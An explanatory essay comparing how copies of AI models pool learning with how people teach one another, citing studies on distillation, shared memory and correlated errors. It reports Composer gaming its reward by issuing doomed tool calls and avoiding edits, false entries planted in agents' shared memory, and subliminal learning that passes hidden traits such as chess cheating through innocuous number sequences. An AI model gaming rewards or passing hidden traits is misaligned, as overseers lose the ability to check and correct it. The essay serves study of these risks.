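Anything passed between copies of a model can carry private information. *RADE* notes that people have extracted memorized training text from language models. A model is unlikely to memorize a phone number mentioned once, but it could learn one that appears dozens of times in a customer's records, as a model learned Tan and colleagues' secret numbers. Storing old conversations for rehearsal creates another copy of that data to protect. Giving each customer a separate adapter would keep their information separate, but nobody else would benefit from it.

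Pooling also spreads mistakes. Jackson and colleagues describe two that got into Composer. At first they threw out examples in which the model had tried to use a software tool with an invalid command. Failed commands therefore never earned a bad reward, and the model learned to issue them on tasks it would probably fail. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, the model learned to ask the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor noticed the second problem because the model was editing less and less. Habits like these reach every user of that version of Composer, whereas a person's would affect only one employer.

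Someone could also plant a false lesson. If every conversation updated the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist, according to Transformer. A shared store of notes may be even easier to attack, because a single entry can be enough. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, entries didn't show who had written them. One agent found the number 77 under the label it had used for its own answer, 52, and ignored it because it could work out the answer itself. The two agents that each had half of a problem couldn't check entries this way. When the researchers put the missing value in the store themselves, all four models they tested retrieved it, though the agents had no way to tell that it was correct.

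Agents may also hold on to a false lesson. Asawa and colleagues found that leading models often stuck to early conclusions about a database even after feedback showed they were wrong. A false lesson in a note is easy to delete, but if it is in the weights, the developer has to either go back to an earlier version, losing everything the model has learned since, or try to train the mistake out. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any storage that agents share as a communication channel, with separate areas for different agents and a log of what each one wrote.

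### Patel's case for pooling, and his doubts

In his January 2025 essay on automated firms, Patel argued that people were overlooking the collective advantages of AI workers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees only filtered reports of what goes on in the company, but Patel imagined a "mega-Sundar", a central model that sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what each has learned from every customer and engineering decision. A new copy would start with everything the others knew, whereas people spend years or decades learning a job. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly described how such firms would work.

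By June 2025, Patel (2025) was stressing that models were still far from pooling what their copies learn. After more than a hundred hours of trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, he found that they didn't improve with practice as his human editors did. A model could learn his taste during a session but lost it at the end. He compared using written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong. He wrote that summaries were unreliable even in programming, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

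Patel gave even odds that AI would learn office work on the job as well as a person by 2032. He thought that if this happened, copies that pooled their learning could amount to a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adopted a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that agents might do different jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind", which would learn from them in batches by distillation. He expected gradual progress, with human-level learning on the job perhaps another 5 to 10 years away.

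Several people thought he was too pessimistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning could work much like people noticing what went well and adjusting. He wrote that current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree. One writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, and expected companies to reach it through weekly and then daily fine-tuning on data from the job. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less skeptical about the pace of progress. Others doubted that the problem mattered so much. Nathan Lambert of the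 Allen Institute for AI argued that larger systems would become indistinguishable from human learners anyway.

The 2026 results count against Patel's saxophone comparison, at least for work done in text. Like Patel's students, each copy in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study started fresh with a record of what earlier copies had done, and the success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. Cursor's updates are already more frequent than the daily ones in *AI 2027*, but they teach general habits rather than the details of one person's job.

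Agents still have trouble with those details, which Patel said his editors pick up. Each task in *Continual Learning Exam* is a series of five assignments from one job, and the later assignments depend on things like a client's preferences or an earlier mistake. An agent has to pass each assignment to get to the next. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs.

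## How does pooling between copies compare with teaching between people?

People can tell one another far less than the trillion bits that the model copies Hinton describes exchange. Christophe Coupé and colleagues recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading short texts aloud, and found that all the languages conveyed roughly 39 bits per second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains that they multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which was 5 to 8 bits depending on the language. Spanish speakers talk quickly but put less information into each syllable, while Vietnamese speakers do the opposite.

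At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 810 years to convey a trillion bits. A full update to a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, is 16 trillion bits and would take 13,000 years.

### How much of the message is new?

An update can't contain more information about the data than the data itself does. Suppose a copy reads a million tokens and gives each correct token a probability of one half, so that each token provides one bit of new information. The copy can then learn at most a million bits about that text, however many weights it changes. A person could say that much in about 7 hours.

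One bit per token is on the low side. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model can learn at most 16 bits from a token early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of the rest. Some of those bits are hardly worth keeping, such as whether an author wrote "big" or "large".

| What someone would have to say | Bits | Time at 39 bits per second |
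|---|---|---|
| All that is new in a million tokens, at 1 bit each | 1 million | 7 hours |
| The same, at 3 bits each | 3 million | 21 hours |
| What a thousand copies could learn from a million tokens each, at 1 bit | 1 billion | 297 days |
| Hinton's message | 1 trillion | 810 years |
| A full update at 16 bits per parameter | 16 trillion | 13,000 years |

In the Covenant-72B training run, each copy read about 12 million tokens between exchanges. At 3 bits per token, that text contained 36 million bits of surprise. Even after heavy compression, the update each copy sent was about 16 billion bits long, more than 400 times as much.

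Sending the text itself would take far less data. A million tokens take up about 17 million bits, or 2 megabytes, while the full update takes up 2 terabytes. Developers send updates so that the other copies don't have to train on the text themselves. A person can lend a friend a book in seconds, but the friend still has to read it to learn what's in it.

Pooling gives copies an advantage over people, who can't listen to a thousand others at once, and the advantage grows with the number of copies. If a thousand copies each read a different million tokens, each could in principle end up with a billion bits after doing a thousandth of the reading. That is a thousand times less than Hinton's trillion, and averaging loses some of it, especially facts that only one copy came across.

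The figure of 39 bits per second is also too high for speech, because Coupé and colleagues judged how predictable each syllable was from only the one before it, whereas a listener can use the whole conversation. At 150 words a minute and one bit per character, speech carries about 15 bits per second. Listeners remember even less, about 2 bits per second by Landauer's estimate. At that rate, learning a million bits would take 139 hours, so memory limits human teaching more than speech does.

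Still, a few bits can greatly help a learner who has almost mastered a skill. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can bring out much of an ability a model already has, while teaching it a new one takes orders of magnitude more information. Similarly, a piano teacher who says "relax your wrist" conveys very little information, but it may be all the pupil needed.

### Teaching with probabilities

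Digital models can also teach one another by distillation, which conveys more information than human teaching because the student can imitate a probability for every possible answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW. An image-recognition network may assign nearly all the probability to "BMW" but still give "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot". A student trained on these probabilities can learn which other things look like cars, which it couldn't learn from the answer "BMW" alone.

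The useful probabilities are often so small that a student would barely notice them. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a number T, called the temperature. If the network gives answer i a score of zᵢ, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … ]

Suppose the scores for "BMW", "garbage truck" and "carrot" are 10, 4 and 0. With the usual T of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.005%. With a T of 5, they are 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but these probabilities are much easier to learn from.

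"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested whether a small network could learn from a large one, using pictures of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 test errors. The small one made 146 when it learned from the correct answers alone, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities for each digit, which had been softened (made more even). The large network had practiced on pictures shifted by a pixel or two, and the small one picked up some of the benefit without seeing any shifted pictures. The comparison is a little unfair, because the small network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against memorizing its examples.

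The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training pictures. The network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once the researchers had corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

Distillation can also reduce the number of examples a student needs. A speech recognizer trained on a large collection of recordings correctly identified 58.9% of short stretches of sound. A recognizer trained on only 3% of the collection scored 44.5% when it learned from the correct answers and 57.0% when it learned from another model's probabilities.

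Unlike averaging weights, distillation works between models that started from different random weights. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognizers from different random weights and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. A new model trained on those averaged predictions reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain. All ten had trained on the same recordings, so this was easier than pooling what models learn from different data.

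A human teacher can't recite a probability for every possible answer, but can say that a sloppy 7 looks a bit like a 1. People also explain the reasons for their answers.

### Traits that pass through numbers

One copy of a model can pass a trait to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that the preference passed between models made from the same base model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

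*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and adding a fixed list to them, called a steering vector, can push its behavior in a particular direction. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way that depends on that model's weights. A student that learns to imitate the written numbers learns a similar vector, and so picks up the love of the animal. In a different model, the same numbers may not be linked to the same animal. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, the students learned almost nothing about the animal.

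The effect is also easy to lose. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), student models trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions mentioned wolves in up to 50% of their answers about favorite animals, but in only about 13% when the researchers left those instructions out of the test. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

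Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it after training all the weights of a small model. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common by comparing students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The models in the table are from the Pythia family except in the last row, and the gain is the rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal.

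| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither size nor starting weights | 18% | 1.9 points |
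| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So the models don't have to start from the same base, but the effect is far weaker when they don't. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) similarly describes the effect as most consistent between models with the same base, and possible between others if the teacher writes about a broad range of subjects.

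The shared start mattered much less when students saw the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text while the teacher gave its probabilities for each next token, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these probabilities included the one for "bear". When only the teacher's most likely tokens were used, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the effect between copies of one model and almost eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes. Most of the transfer between different models may therefore have been ordinary distillation.

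Dubiński and colleagues found that copies can pass on skills this way too. They trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. The student could already count letters a little, so a few bits of information may have been enough to bring out an existing ability.

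A skill that was new to the student was much harder to pass on. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small, random neural network, and its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in those outputs. The student trained on the teacher's lists of words and ordinary answers, with all digits removed. Its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. They accounted for none when it trained only on the words the teacher chose, though it did learn to answer with four numbers.

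A copy of a model can pick up traits from another copy's text even when the text doesn't visibly contain them, whereas a pupil couldn't learn arithmetic from a teacher's shopping lists. This is also a danger, because developers can't check for traits that they can't see in the text. Dubiński and colleagues took a model, steered it towards cheating at chess, and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models trained on the numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

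### What a group of people can hold

Pooling gives every copy the same knowledge, so a thousand copies then know no more than one. People communicate slowly and forget most of what they hear, but each person can know different things, so a group can know more than any one of its members.

Suppose each person holds a billion bits, Landauer's estimate, and nine tenths of it is knowledge that everyone has, such as the language and how to cross a road. The other tenth, 100 million bits, is their own. A thousand people would then hold about 101 billion bits between them, a hundred times as much as one person. It would take some 20,000 to 36,000 people to match what the weights of a trillion-parameter model can hold. The one-tenth share is a guess, but even if it were one hundredth, the population of a large city would be enough to match the model.

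Division of labor lets people use this knowledge without learning it. A surgeon can use steel tools without knowing how to make steel. People only need ways to find and trust those who have the knowledge, such as prices, qualifications and recommendations. These often fail, and a hospital can lose a lot of knowledge when an experienced nurse retires. A developer who copies a model avoids that loss because the copy keeps what the model has learned.

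Writing removes some of the limits of speech. One author can reach a million readers, including people born after the author's death. People can also store far more in libraries than in their heads, much as a chatbot can use notes that aren't in its weights.

Over many generations, people also improve on what they inherit, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. No single person has to understand the result. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a local fern, but probably didn't prepare it in the way that makes it a safe staple. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha had inherited a recipe that dealt with the enzyme, so they didn't need to know about it. The explorers' companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha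 took him in.

Language models get most of their knowledge from this human system. A chatbot can hold far more knowledge than any one person because its training text contains trillions of words written by billions of people. Copies of a model could also specialize as people do, but their weights would then differ, and merging them again would risk losing what each had learned.

### Shared mistakes

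Differences between people also help them correct each other. Suppose N judges estimate a weight, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The squared error of their average has N terms for the judges' own errors and N(N − 1) for pairs of judges:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding judges shrinks the second part towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the typical error can't fall below σ√ρ however many judges there are. The table shows the typical error of the average if each judge is off by 10 kilograms.

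| Judges | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.39 | Identical errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| 9 | 3.3 kg | 6.8 kg | 10 kg |
| 100 | 1.0 kg | 6.3 kg | 10 kg |
| No limit | 0 kg | 6.2 kg | 10 kg |

The middle column uses a correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured between nine models from seven companies. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The number of independent judges who would be as useful as N correlated ones is

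N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

which for nine models is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6.

The nine models voting together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when chance alone would produce fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

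Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question. That comparison favors people, because Kohli simulated the panels by sampling from the same human answers used to determine what was correct.

Other studies have found similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were all wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so any method that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, could get at most 94.8% right. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of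 models was only 2.3%, so those correlations can understate how often a whole group fails together.

These are all different models. Copies with the same weights and context give identical answers unless word choice is partly random, so their errors should be even more alike. Chen found that a mixture of different models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

This problem is smaller when copies average their gradients during training. Each copy reads different text, so the effects of chance differences in what they read largely cancel out. But errors that come from the training text as a whole, or from the copies' shared design, remain in every copy.

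Using models from several companies helps only a little. In Chen's main test, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different designs.
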